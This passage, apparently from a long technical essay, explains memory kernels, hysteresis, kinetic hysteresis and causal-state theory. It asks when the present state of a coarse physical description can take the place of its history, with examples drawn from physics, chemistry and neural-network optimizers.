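The system itself has not changed. From the start used above, x still passes through 0.50 once on the way down and once on the way up, and you can still tell from its earlier values whether it is falling or rising. The information that the integral supplied is now in the noise term. So a zero kernel proves that the past is useless for prediction only if the noise term is also unpredictable from the past.

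Widder and Schilling (2026), in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics*, make a general version of this argument for systems in equilibrium or another steady state. They choose a projector that keeps every slowly changing quantity, meaning one whose rate of change and higher derivatives all stay within fixed limits. The fast and slow parts then evolve independently, and the memory term vanishes. They conclude that the memory term measures coupling between the kept and discarded parts and need not represent memory in any physical sense. Their slow quantities may be hard to measure, and few people would choose to record them, but the result is a reason not to treat a kernel as a property of the system alone.

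In *Non-Markovian systems out of equilibrium*, Jung (2021) found another ambiguity in a model of a particle whose velocity is coupled to the velocities of surrounding bath particles. He removed the bath both by solving its equations and substituting, as with y above, and by applying Mori's projector. The two methods gave the same kernel and noise in equilibrium but generally different ones out of equilibrium, even though both resulting equations had the same correlations over time for the particle's velocity. Infinitely many pairs of kernel and noise produce these correlations, so measuring them does not determine a unique pair without a further rule.

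### Calculating the kernel

The kernel depends on the orthogonal dynamics, which is usually as hard to compute as the full system, and often harder, since no real system follows it. Mathematicians have not shown in general that it exists. Widder and Schilling show that it does for Mori's projector if the kept quantity meets certain conditions. For Zwanzig's projector, the usual proof fails even for a single oscillating mass when only its position is kept. Givon, Kupferman and Hald proved in 2005 that solutions exist, in a weaker sense, for an important class of physical systems, but Widder and Schilling know of no proof that these solutions are unique.

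Researchers therefore approximate the memory. *Inverse problems for history-enriched linear model reduction* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including cutting the memory off after a short time, expanding it for long times, expanding the operators in a series and fitting the memory to data. Each relies on an assumption about the kernel, such as how quickly it fades, that the identity does not supply.

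### When the noise may be averaged

If the hidden starting values average to zero for every value of the kept variables, the noise term averages to zero over many runs. In the two-variable system, the average of x then follows the equation with the memory integral but no noise term. Each run still includes the noise term, and the average doesn't show how far individual runs stray from that average.

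To simulate single runs, physicists replace the noise term with a random process. According to *Coarse-graining of overdamped Langevin dynamics via the Mori–Zwanzig formalism* (2018), the reduced equation remains unclosed without such a substitute, which must reproduce the statistics of the original term well. For a system in equilibrium, Mori's projector makes the correlation of the noise with itself at two times proportional to the kernel at the lag between them. This fluctuation-dissipation relation makes sense because the same discarded variables produce both the noise and the kernel. It fixes only the noise's correlations, so most modellers also assume that the noise is Gaussian. Widder and Schilling call this assumption controversial because nobody knows in advance whether the discarded part fluctuates much faster than the kept one.

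They also question what such a simulation achieves. If the kept variable and the noise are both Gaussian, running the equation produces a Gaussian process with exactly the correlations that the modeller used to find the kernel. Drawing the whole trajectory directly from a Gaussian distribution gives the same result with fewer numerical errors. According to *Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* (2021), Philip Pechukas showed in 1967 that the form of the equation follows from steady statistics and sufficient smoothness, without using mechanics. Widder and Schilling likewise derive every main property of Mori's equation without a projector. Fitting an equation with a kernel to a record therefore gives only weak evidence about what caused the memory. Their objection to simulation applies less to forecasting, where the modeller has the recent past of one particular run and uses the kernel to weigh it.

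### Turning memory back into variables

The derivation also works in reverse. If z is the value of the integral in the equation with the kernel 0.5e^(−c(t−s)), then differentiating gives z′ = −cz + 0.5x, so x and z together form a system with no memory. Physicists call this Markovian embedding. They add enough variables to the reduced description that its present values contain all the information about the past that the kernel supplied.

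Removing the memory takes one new variable for an exponential kernel, and one for each distinct rate of decay for a sum of exponentials, however many hidden variables produced it. In Jung's model, solving and substituting gives a kernel with one term per bath particle, each decaying at its own rate. If a thousand bath particles all had the same rate, one extra variable would replace them all. No finite sum of exponentials exactly matches a kernel that falls as a power of the elapsed time, although a handful may come close over a limited period.

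Another example is a mass on a spring of which one records only the position x. Wang and colleagues find that its instantaneous part is zero, its kernel is the constant −ω², where ω sets how fast it oscillates, and its noise term is the initial velocity v₀:

x′(t) = v₀ − ω² ∫₀ᵗ x(t−s) ds.

The whole past counts equally. Differentiating once gives x″ = −ω²x, which has no integral. The position and velocity together have no memory, like the particle in the first section that moved at constant speed. A kernel can therefore last forever even when a single extra measurement would make it unnecessary.

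The new variable need not exist in the original system. If y were twice as large and acted on x half as strongly, the kernel and every prediction about x would be the same. An embedding recovers the combination of hidden variables that affects the kept ones, in arbitrary units, and several different hidden systems may produce the same combination. Engineers also use programs to find such variables. *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling* (2026) describes recurrent neural networks that compress the history of the kept variables into an internal state, update it at each step, and use it to supply the missing term.

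### Kernels estimated from data

When the hidden equations are unknown, a long record of the kept variables may be enough to estimate the kernel. Lin and colleagues do this in discrete time. Write g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on for the kept variables at equally spaced moments. The discrete version of Mori's equation is

gₙ₊₁ = Ω₀gₙ + Ω₁gₙ₋₁ + Ω₂gₙ₋₂ + … + noise,

where the matrices Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on play the part of the kernel. Let C(k) be the matrix of average products between the variables at one moment and the variables k steps earlier. The best linear prediction from the present alone uses Ω₀ = C(1)C(0)⁻¹. If the record had no linear memory, applying Ω₀ twice would also give the best prediction two steps ahead, and C(2) would equal Ω₀C(1). The next matrix measures the shortfall: Ω₁ = (C(2) − Ω₀C(1))C(0)⁻¹. Each later matrix comes from the earlier ones in the same way, so the method assumes nothing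 about the shape of the kernel.

They tested the method on the Lorenz '96 system, a simplified model of weather around a circle of latitude. It has 20 variables arranged in a ring, and each changes according to

φᵢ′ = (φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ₋₂)φᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ + 8.

The system is chaotic, and small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.62 time units (the Lyapunov time). Lin and colleagues recorded four of the 20 variables every 0.01 time units during a run of 100,000 units.

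The kernel they recovered faded to zero after a finite time, so forecasting needs only a limited stretch of the past. But that stretch was longer than the Lyapunov time, and they think simple formulas would miss the kernel's complicated shape. The correlations of the leftover noise matched the kernel, as the fluctuation-dissipation relation requires. They also measured how much of each variable's value carries over to the next prediction, 0.3 time units later. In the matrix fitted directly to that interval, between 28% and 33% carried over for the four variables. Running only the instantaneous part of the continuous equation forward for the same time gave between 95% and 100%. With 16 variables missing, the instantaneous part describes the system badly over even half a Lyapunov time.

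For the forecasting test, they took 20,000 stretches from a second run, gave the method the recent values of the four variables and set the unknown noise to zero. Forecasts with memory were more accurate than those from the usual memoryless method. The memoryless method did best when its step equalled the whole forecasting interval, because the fitted matrix then includes the average effect of any memory acting within that interval.

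Chemists who simulate molecules often rely on the same effect. They record a molecule's shape at widely spaced times, so that the hidden motions have time to settle in between, and then use a memoryless model. Such a model cannot describe anything faster than the spacing. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) reports that, in two test cases, adding a memory estimated step by step from data allowed a spacing about ten times shorter while still giving the correct average switching times and the correct share of time in each shape. One case was a small peptide that switches between left-handed and right-handed coils. In *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig-reduced models for multiscale systems* (2026), reduced models with memory also made smaller errors on average than the memoryless version when started from a point unlike those used for fitting.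 This advantage depends on estimating the kernel accurately, and according to the paper, longer forecasts will probably need better approximations.

### Momentum in training

Gradient descent with momentum is a case in which the kernel is known exactly. Write gₜ for the gradient at step t, and call the running sum m the velocity. Substituting the rule mₜ₊₁ = βmₜ + gₜ into itself repeatedly removes the velocity from the weight update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ₊₁:

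θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ − η(βgₜ₋₁ + β²gₜ₋₂ + … + βᵗg₀) − ηβᵗ⁺¹m₀.

The present gradient gives the instantaneous part, the earlier gradients give the memory, and the initial velocity m₀ gives the term that depends on the discarded variable's starting value. Most programs set m₀ to zero at the start of a run, so that last term vanishes. For β = 0.9, the kernel is 0.9ᵏ, where k is the age of a gradient in steps. A gradient ten steps old has 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times the weight of a new one, and a gradient fifty steps old has about 0.005 times the weight.

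When a network is trained with momentum, its weights alone are a reduced description with memory. Suppose a network has a single weight, now equal to 1, with a gradient of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum coefficient of 0.9. The weight will be 0.45 after the next step if it was 1.5 one step ago, but 1.35 if it was 0.5. Both networks would behave identically if training stopped now.

Separation of time scales applies here too. The weights on past gradients, 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, add up to 10, so when the gradient hardly changes over a few dozen steps, momentum acts like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate ten times as large. This approximation fails when the gradient changes quickly. It also fails if a program saves the network's weights but not the velocity and then resumes with m = 0. The sum then has to build up again, and under a constant gradient the run ends up nine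 full-speed steps behind where it would have been.

Adding the velocity to the description removes the memory, and so does adding the previous weights. Because θₜ − θₜ₋₁ equals −ηmₜ, the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁),

so with a constant learning rate, the last two copies of the weights contain all that the older gradients contributed. This holds even when each gradient came from a different batch of data, since the difference between the two copies already includes the effect of those batches. Given the next batch, the odds of the next step no longer depend on earlier gradients. Any memory from the order of the data remains, and removing it still takes the sampler's position. Theorists of very wide networks also obtain memory kernels, but theirs can arise without momentum, from averaging over the weights.

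Adam, an optimizer often used to train language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Their usual decay factors are 0.9 and 0.999, so the average of squares has a half-life of about 693 steps. The size of each step depends on the gradient average divided by the square root of the average of squares. This ratio can be calculated from the last two copies of the weights, but the two averages can't, and the next step depends on both.

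## Why can two materials with the same readings respond differently?

Most of the kernels in the last section fade, so an observer who starts recording late only has to wait for the influence of the unrecorded past to die out. A magnet, however, can sit on a shelf for years and keep the magnetisation that an old field gave it, and watching it for longer doesn't reveal how it was magnetised. Its response to a new field depends on how it reached its present condition, which physicists call hysteresis. Magnetic hysteresis occurs because a magnet has many internal arrangements that are all stable in the same field. A strong enough field pushes the material from one arrangement into another, and the material stays there when the field is removed. Two samples in different arrangements can therefore give identical readings but respond differently to the same new field.

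### Two relays

In 1935 the physicist Ferenc Preisach modelled a magnet as a collection of independent switches that respond only to the applied field. *Memory formation in matter* (Keim, Paulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses his model to explain hysteresis. Each switch, or relay, contributes +1 to the magnetisation when it is up and −1 when it is down. It flips up when the field rises past an upper threshold and down when the field falls past a lower one. Between the thresholds it stays as it was.

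A simple example is a magnet with two relays, P and Q. P flips up at a field of 1 and down at −1, and Q flips up at 2 and down at −2. An experimenter prepares two samples by different routes and then applies the same test field to both.

| Stage | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Saturate | Field 3: P up, Q up, total +2 | Field −3: P down, Q down, total −2 |
| Reverse | Field −1.5: P down, Q up, total 0 | Field 1.5: P up, Q down, total 0 |
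| Return | Field 0: P down, Q up, total 0 | Field 0: P up, Q down, total 0 |
| Test | Field 1.2: P up, Q up, total +2 | Field 1.2: P up, Q down, total 0 |

After the field returns to 0, the field and the magnetisation are the same in both samples, but a field of 1.2 then raises the first sample's magnetisation to +2 and leaves the second's at 0. We can predict each response from the positions of the relays, or from the last turning point of the field, which was −1.5 for the first sample and 1.5 for the second. The earlier magnetisation readings are also enough, because the first sample's magnetisation fell to 0 from +2, while the second's rose to 0 from −2.

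An observer who begins recording after the return to 0 has none of this information. Both samples read 0 as long as the field stays between −1 and 1, so the observer can learn how the relays are arranged only by moving the field far enough to flip one, which changes the arrangement.

### Many relays, and what wipes them

A system with more relays can hold more history. Ten relays with thresholds at ±1, ±2 and so on up to ±10 can each be up or down at field 0, which gives 1,024 arrangements but only 11 possible totals. A total of 0 can come from 252 arrangements, and no two of them respond the same way to a rising field. As the field passes 4, for example, the total jumps by 2 if the fourth relay was down and doesn't change if it was up. A sweep up to 10 therefore reveals each relay's initial state and leaves them all up.

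The last turning point is no longer enough to identify the arrangement. If the experimenter saturates the sample upwards, lowers the field to −7.5 and then raises it to 4.5, relays 8 to 10 are up, 5 to 7 are down and 1 to 4 are up. Predicting the response now requires both turning points. A series of swings can store several turning points if each swing is smaller than the last, because a larger swing erases the record of the smaller ones before it. Returning the field to −7.5 puts relays 1 to 7 down again, so the arrangement no longer records the turning point at 4.5.

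In what Keim and colleagues call return-point memory, bringing the field back to an earlier turning point restores the state the system had there, provided the field has stayed between the earlier extremes. They simulated 50,000 relays with randomly spread thresholds and found that the magnetisation curve changes slope as the field passes an old turning point. An experimenter can read the old value from this change in slope, but passing the turning point erases the memory of it. A combination lock works similarly, since turning its one dial back and forth through smaller and smaller angles sets several wheels.

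The parts of a real magnet do influence each other. Keim and colleagues report that James Sethna and others proved in 1993 that return-point memory survives this if a relay flipping up only ever makes it easier, never harder, for others to flip up. Engineers rely on the same regularity. One model in a review by Shafiei Dizaji and Shafiei Dizaji (2026), *Neural Network-Based Modeling of Hysteretic Systems*, predicts a material's response using only the present input and the input and output at the relevant earlier turning point.

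In some materials, only the largest past input matters. Keim and colleagues describe an experiment in which a piston pressed down on a crumpled plastic sheet in a tube. After a long time under 2.6 kg, the piston's height at any load below 2.6 kg was the same whether the load was rising or falling. A heavier load moved the sheet to a new curve of height against load, and a long time under 5 kg made that curve reproducible too. The height under a 1 kg load therefore depends on the heaviest load the sheet has carried.

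Repetition can also erase a memory. When an experimenter shears a suspension of particles back and forth by two alternating amounts, the particles at first settle into positions that reflect both amounts. After many cycles, their positions reflect only the larger one. Adding noise preserves the memory of both, because it keeps undoing the particles' adjustment to the larger amount, so they can keep adjusting to the smaller one.

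### Memory that lasts and memory that fades

Unlike a memory kernel, relays do not weight past fields by their age. Holding the field at 1.5 for an hour has the same effect on P and Q as reaching 1.5 for a moment, and reaching it twice has the same effect as reaching it once. A turning point from last year has as much effect as one from a minute ago, unless a larger swing has occurred since.

Hysteresis is rate-independent when the response depends only on the sequence of the field's turning points, not on how fast the field moved between them. This requires the field to change much more slowly than the relays respond. If a relay takes a second to flip and the field is above its threshold for only a hundredth of a second, the relay may not flip, so the response also depends on the field's speed. Shafiei Dizaji and Shafiei Dizaji describe a model for rate-dependent materials that receives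 both the input and its rate of change. Without the rate of change, the model's errors on a rate-dependent example were very large.

Rate-independence can also fail when the field changes very slowly, because heat can switch a relay without help from the field. In *The Kovacs effect in model glasses*, Bertin, Bouchaud and colleagues use a standard formula for the average wait before this happens, τ = τ₀e^(E/T), where E is the height of the energy barrier, T is the temperature in the same units and τ₀ is a very short time. Raising the barrier from ten times T to forty times T multiplies the wait by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Memory that lasts in practice is therefore still fading, but too slowly for anyone to notice.

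A system that reaches thermal equilibrium loses all memory of its past. Keim and colleagues compare a liquid full of tiny particles with dry grains. In the liquid, stirring leaves an imprint of its direction on the arrangement of the particles, but their random motion soon erases it. Dry grains are too heavy for heat to move, so the same kind of imprint lasts until something disturbs them.

### The Kovacs effect

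Glasses are slow to reach equilibrium, and their memory depends on time in a way that the relays' memory does not. In 1963 André Kovacs published the classic demonstration of this in polyvinyl acetate, a polymer. He kept the pressure fixed throughout, as *The Kovacs effect* (2009) notes. Bertin and colleagues reproduce his results and describe the procedure. He first cooled a sample directly from 40 °C to 30 °C and followed its volume until it settled. He then started again from 40 °C but cooled the polymer further, to 10, 15 or 25 °C, where its volume began to shrink towards a smaller value. He then quickly warmed it to 30 °C, timing this so that its volume just after warming, including the small immediate expansion, equalled the settled volume at 30 °C.

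Although the pressure, temperature and volume were now all at their equilibrium values for 30 °C, the volume rose to a maximum and then came back down. The colder the intermediate temperature, the higher the maximum and the sooner it occurred. *From proteins to grains* (2019) concludes that pressure, volume and temperature did not fully characterise the sample.

Keim and colleagues explain the hump by parts of the material that relax at different speeds. Suppose the volume's excess over its 30 °C value is the sum of a fast part, which shrinks to 37% in one hour, and a slow part, which takes ten hours. During the cold spell the fast part drops below its 30 °C value, while the slow part, still adjusting from 40 °C, stays above. If they stand at −0.5 and +0.5 at the moment of warming, the excess is zero, and t hours later it is

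0.5e^(−0.1t) − 0.5e^(−t).

This rises to about 0.35 after 2.6 hours and then returns to zero. In a sample that settled at 30 °C, both parts are zero and the volume stays constant. The volume and the size of the slow part together distinguish the two samples, without any record of their past temperatures.

In this example the memory fades as the slow part relaxes, so the effect is closer to the kernels of the last section than to the relays. Real glasses have a wide range of relaxation times, and in one of the models that Bertin and colleagues study, a glass below a certain temperature never reaches equilibrium. The length of the cold spell can also affect the later response. Similarly, when experimenters compressed a crumpled plastic sheet and then partly released it, the force on the container rose, peaked and fell, and the time of the peak was proportional to how long they had compressed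 the sheet.

Bertin and colleagues argue that the volume usually leaves out a whole distribution. In a simple chain of spins, neighbouring spins that point the same way form blocks, and the energy depends on the number of boundaries between blocks. A chain cooled and held at a low temperature for the right time has the same average block length as a chain in equilibrium at a higher temperature, but a different spread of lengths, with fewer short blocks. When the cooled chain is warmed to that higher temperature, new boundaries appear inside its long blocks, so its energy rises before it falls.

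Granular materials give a similar result. Experimenters tapped one sample of grains weakly, one moderately and one strongly until all three had the same density, then tapped all three moderately. The weakly tapped sample loosened before compacting further, while the strongly tapped one at first compacted faster than the moderately tapped one.

If the extra variables cause the hump, removing them should remove it. *Kovacs Effect in a Fragile Glass Model* describes a model in which switching off the interaction between the fast and slow parts leaves essentially one variable to describe the system, and the effect disappears. With one variable, two samples with the same reading are in the same state, so they respond the same way. A later review, *Speedups in nonequilibrium thermal relaxation* (2025), finds that this kind of relaxation is common in complex systems but also occurs in very simple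 ones, so a hump alone does not show that a material has a complicated interior.

### Kinetic hysteresis

Physicists also use the word "hysteresis" for an effect that comes from how an observer records a system. *Emergent memory and kinetic hysteresis in strongly driven networks* (Hartich and Godec, 2020) studies a method called milestoning, in which the observer marks a few states as milestones and records the last one the system visited. In a magnet, several states can share one reading, whereas in a milestoned record one state can also produce several readings. This happens because the reading for a state between two milestones depends on which milestone the system came from, while in lumping each state has a fixed reading.

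*Milestoning Markov-jump dynamics* (Schwarz, Hartich and Godec, 2026) gives an example with four states in a row, 1, 2, 3 and 4, of which all but 3 are milestones. When the system crosses from 2 to 4, it passes through 3, and the record reads 2 until the system reaches 4. On the reversed path, the system goes from 4 through 3 to 2, and the record reads 4 until the system reaches 2. Reversing the path therefore does not exactly reverse the record. The record of the reversed path differs from the reversed record only during the final crossing, and not during short trips into 3 that return to the same milestone. This difference is called kinetic hysteresis.

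Kinetic hysteresis needs no stable internal arrangements, and the system may leave state 3 almost at once. It appears even in a system at equilibrium, which on average loses no energy to its surroundings. By contrast, a magnet taken round its loop loses energy on each cycle in proportion to the loop's area, which for relay P is 2 × 2 = 4 units.

The record can, however, mislead anyone who uses it to measure energy loss, or dissipation. Physicists estimate dissipation by comparing the probability of a path with that of its reverse. At equilibrium the two are equal and the dissipation is zero. Reversing the record itself can give a false estimate. In the four-state example, the wait at 2 before a move to 4 includes the time spent crossing state 3, but the wait before a move to 1 does not. If the record shows 1, then 2, then 4, its reverse shows 4, 2, 1, with a wait at 2 that is on average too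 long for a move to 1. The reversed record therefore looks less probable than the original, and the estimated dissipation is above zero even though the system is at equilibrium.

Hartich and Godec compare the error to reversing a film of a moving ball without reversing its velocity. They correct it by reversing the path first and then applying the milestones. Ignoring the waiting times and using only the order of the milestones also gives the correct dissipation, as long as no cycle among the hidden states dissipates energy.

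### When the hidden steps are fast

Kinetic hysteresis can still produce false dissipation when the hidden steps are fast, even though fast hidden variables leave little memory. Schwarz and colleagues show this in the four-state example. Jumps from 2 to 3, and from 3 in either direction, happen at a rate λ, and jumps from 2 to 1 at a much lower rate κ. As λ grows, the waits at state 2 approach the exponential distribution of a memoryless process. But the average wait is about 3/λ before a move to 4 and 2.5/λ before a move to 1, so both averages shrink while their ratio stays about the same. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two waiting-time distributions, which is zero when they are identical and measures how much they differ, settles at about 0.079. Passages from 1 through 2 to 4 continue at a pace set by the slow jumps, so the false dissipation persists.

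This seems to conflict with the earlier paper *Violation of Local Detailed Balance Despite a Clear Time-Scale Separation* (Hartich and Godec, 2021), which states that kinetic hysteresis almost vanishes once the record becomes memoryless. But that statement also assumes that crossings are short compared with the waits at the milestones. In the four-state example, the crossing takes up a sixth of the average wait before a move to 4, however large λ is. Fast hidden steps do not make crossings short compared with the waits if the system leaves the milestones equally fast.

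Lumping can also underestimate dissipation, as Hartich and Godec show in a model of F₁-ATPase, a rotary enzyme that turns in steps of 90° and 30° as it consumes ATP, the cell's fuel. They merged each pair of states that the 90° step connects. Under conditions typical of a living cell, the hidden steps were about 140 times faster than the visible ones, and the lumped record was almost memoryless apart from very short waits. Yet the dissipation calculated from the lumped rates was only about half the true value. Very occasionally, the motor steps forward and then straight back before the hidden states settle. These rare reversals hardly affect a forecast of the motor's rotation, but they make backward steps look far more likely than they would be if the hidden states had settled. When Hartich and Godec used three milestones instead of the three merged pairs, they could calculate the energy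 from each ATP molecule exactly from the odds of a forward or backward step.

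## Can extra present variables take the place of history?

In the examples so far, the past helped because the description had left something out, such as the particle's velocity or the positions of a magnet's relays. This suggests that a coarse description needs history only to replace the variables it dropped. A short proof supports this, but it doesn't guarantee that the missing variable is small, easy to read or visible in the description's own past.

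### A ceiling on what history can add

Let X be the full present state, z = f(X) the coarse one and F the coarse variable's future. Let H be the history, which may be earlier values of z or a log of inputs. If X screens off H from F, then

I(H; F | z) ≤ I(X; F | z).

The left side is the number of bits by which the history improves a prediction based on z, and the right side is the number of bits by which the full present state would improve it. On average, then, the history cannot help more than the full present state.

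The proof uses the chain rule for information: what two sources reveal together equals what one reveals plus what the other then adds. Taking X and H in both orders gives

I(X, H; F | z) = I(X; F | z) + I(H; F | X, z)
I(X, H; F | z) = I(H; F | z) + I(X; F | H, z).

The last term of the top line is zero, because X screens off H and already contains z. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(H; F | z) = I(X; F | z) − I(X; F | H, z),

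and the subtracted term cannot be negative. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* contains this proof for the case where H is the coarse variable's own past. The result is a conditional form of the data processing inequality, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains as the rule that processing data cannot create information.

The subtracted term is the information the full state would still add for someone who already has the history. In the three-state chain with unequal exits, the record's own past supplies 0.010 bits of the 0.070-bit ceiling. In the coin chain, a log of the tosses supplies the whole one-bit ceiling, while the past letters supply none of it. For a closed description the ceiling is zero, so no history of any kind improves the prediction.

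The inequality can fail if X leaves out something that links the past to the future. Suppose an experimenter reverses the field on a magnet every hour. The relay positions don't include this schedule, so a log of past fields would help even someone who knew every relay position predict the next field, and therefore the magnetisation. Adding the schedule to X fixes this, as does asking only how the magnet will respond to a given next field. A network's full training state includes the position in the data for the same reason.

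### Adding variables one at a time

Suppose an observer adds a variable v that is also a function of X. The ceiling then falls by exactly what v contributes:

I(X; F | z, v) = I(X; F | z) − I(v; F | z).

Adding enough useful present variables will bring the ceiling on the history's value to zero, but adding only some of them can make a particular history more useful. Suppose the full state contains two fair coins, the next reading will show the first coin, and the log recorded only the second. The log alone doesn't help predict the next reading. Neither does measuring whether the coins match, but the log and that measurement together determine the first coin. Adding the measurement raises the value of the history from zero to one bit, so a description that seems memoryless can show memory once it is improved.

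### Shalizi and Moore's macrostates

Shalizi and Moore use the search for missing variables to define a macrostate, the kind of state that thermodynamics describes by pressure or temperature. People start with whatever they can observe and want to predict. If those readings have memory, they look for more variables, which divide the full states into finer groups. The search ends when the current group predicts later groups as well as the full history does. Shalizi and Moore propose that the groups at that point are good macrostates. Many refinements may qualify, so Shalizi and Moore choose the coarsest, which consists of the causal states of the observed record.

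Two pasts share a causal state if they give the same odds for every possible future. In the record A A B A A B, the pasts fall into three classes: those ending in B, in B A and in A A. These classes correspond to the three states of the underlying cycle, so they distinguish the two states that were both recorded as A.

Causal states always have the Markov property. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and the physicist James Crutchfield prove this by considering two pasts in the same causal state, each followed by the letter s. If the longer pasts gave different odds for some later sequence w, the original pasts would give different odds for s followed by w, because both give the same odds for s. But pasts in the same causal state give the same odds for every future sequence, so the longer pasts must also share a causal state. The present state and the next letter therefore determine the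 next state. Since the odds of the next letter depend only on the present state, so do the odds of the next state.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that no equally accurate sorting of pasts is simpler. Combining pasts from two causal states would mix two different sets of odds for the future, and the mixture is more uncertain than the two are on average. Any sorting that predicts as well must therefore match or subdivide the causal states, apart from pasts of zero probability. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure complexity by the entropy of the classes, which they call statistical complexity. For the A A B record, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

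The present letter of that record carries 0.92 bits, which leaves 0.67 bits for an extra variable to supply. A lamp that lights only in state 2 would supply them, and so would one that lights in states 2 and 3. Shalizi and Moore show that a smallest extra variable exists whenever the causal states refine the readings, and that usually many such variables exist. For example, an observer who knows a gas's pressure and volume can complete the description with either its temperature or its number of molecules. Shalizi and Moore concede that experiments may not be able to measure any of the candidates. In that case, an observer can still build the causal states from recorded readings. This removes the memory from the model, but the observer still needs the record.

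The search can also lead to fewer distinctions. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, and turning a rod end over end changes nothing. An observer who recorded which way the rods pointed would find that opposite directions predict the same future, and could treat them as one state.

### How the theory handles path dependence

Spin glasses, which are magnets with disordered interactions, look like a counterexample. Their response to an oscillating field varies with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude, and their slowest changes can take geological time. Shalizi and Moore attribute this to the large number of stable arrangements and the widely varying energy barriers between them. On any time scale, some barriers are effectively impassable, so the sample stays in one region and moves slowly between the arrangements inside it.

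The present probability of each arrangement can take the place of the history. Suppose there are two arrangements, and each hour 10% of the samples in the first move to the second while 5% of those in the second move back. If 40% of the samples are in the first now, 39% will be there in an hour, whether that share has been falling from 80% for hours or an experimenter has just prepared the samples that way.

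This shows that path dependence is compatible with the Markov property, but the list of probabilities is hard to use in an experiment. It may be enormous, and an experimenter can't measure it from one sample, because a sample is in only one arrangement at any moment. The experimenter has to estimate the probabilities from many samples prepared the same way, or calculate them from how the sample was prepared.

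Shalizi and Moore also remark that one can treat a ferromagnet's response as a function either of its past fields or of its present field and magnetisation. The present field and magnetisation are enough for a single relay but not for the two relays of the last section. Their theory doesn't depend on this remark. The magnetisation records that led to the two samples belong to different causal states, and the relay positions are the present variables that separate them.

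### Rebuilding the state from delayed readings

Sometimes a record of one quantity contains the entire hidden state. The mathematician Floris Takens proved this in 1981 for a broad class of deterministic systems. *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable* (2015) states the result as follows. The states form a smooth, bounded space M of dimension d, the rule T that advances the state by one step is smooth and reversible, and h is a smooth measurement. Then, for typical T and h, the list of 2d + 1 successive readings

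h(x), h(Tx), …, h(T²ᵈx)

is different for every state x and varies smoothly with it. Five readings are therefore enough for a typical system with two variables. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli later extended the theorem so that the number of readings depends on the dimension of the set on which the system settles, even if that set lies in a space of far higher dimension.

Some natural measurements are not typical in Takens' sense. The energy of a frictionless pendulum never changes, so no number of energy readings reveals its position. Takens' conditions also limit the number of states that recur periodically (*An Information Criterion for Inferring Coupling in Distributed Dynamical Systems*, 2016). The theorem does not protect against noise. According to *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016), the list of readings may place distant states close together, and then a small measurement error becomes a large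 error in the inferred state. Other versions of the theorem cover systems under outside forcing.

Engineers have an older condition for linear systems, called observability, which determines when a record of measurements is enough to recover the full state. The two-variable system with x′ = −x + y satisfies it, since y equals x′ + x. In a linear system with known inputs, a hidden variable that can leave no trace in the record also has no effect on the record's future. In systems with thresholds or chance, a hidden variable can affect the record's future without having left a trace in its past. A relay's position has no effect on the magnetisation's changes until the field reaches a threshold, and a fresh coin toss is independent of the letters before it.

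### Infinite states and full-sized states

Even a tiny system can have infinitely many causal states. In the three-state chain with unequal exits, each further A after a B changes the odds of the next letter, so each run length is a separate causal state. Storing the current causal state takes about 2.95 bits on average, more than twice the 1.36 bits needed to identify the chain's actual state, and still gives worse predictions than knowing the actual state.

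Some systems need a variable with a continuum of possible values to replace their history. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, consider an observer who knows the rules of a two-state hidden chain but sees only the symbols it produces. The observer's best summary of the past is the probability that the chain is in its first state, updated with each new symbol. In their example, the possible values of this probability form a Cantor set, which is the set of points left after removing the middle of a line segment, then the middle of each remaining piece, and so on forever. They report that hidden chains generally have infinite sets like this, and that their statistical complexity is then infinite.

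There are two replies. First, an approximation often needs little memory. For the three-state chain, the last two letters predict almost as well as the whole record. For harder cases, Jurgens and Crutchfield calculate how fast the required memory grows as the observer demands more precision. Second, the memory requirement is infinite because the observer has to infer the hidden state from symbols. An instrument that read the two-state chain directly would need to report only one bit.

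An extra variable can also be as large as the full state. The full state X can always replace history, so the claim that some present variable can do so is trivially true unless the variable is also required to be small. For the ten relays of the last section, all ten positions are needed.

In the Ehrenfest model, at the other extreme, the number of molecules in one chamber is enough to predict its own future. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calculates that the entropy of this number is about ½ log₂(πeN/2) bits for N molecules, against N bits for the full arrangement. For 40 molecules, that is 3.7 bits against 40, and for a million molecules it is 11 bits against a million. Shalizi and Moore estimate that specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, while specifying its full state takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Good small descriptions therefore exist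 for some systems, but the inequality doesn't show which ones.

### Variables that are costly to read

Mutual information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They fix a set V of models that the predictor may use and write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average error, in terms of log probability, that any model in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information is then

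I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible model, and it is proportional to R² if V contains only straight-line fits with Gaussian errors of fixed size.

When V is restricted, processing can create usable information, so the ceiling on history no longer holds. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to predict X². The best straight line through the data is flat, so X is useless to a linear model even though it determines X². If an old log happens to contain X², the model can use it to predict perfectly. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. With unlimited computing, a message encrypted with the RSA method carries the same information as the plain text, but only the plain text is useful to any realistic reader. A computer whose memory now holds the encrypted copy may have a log that holds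 the original.

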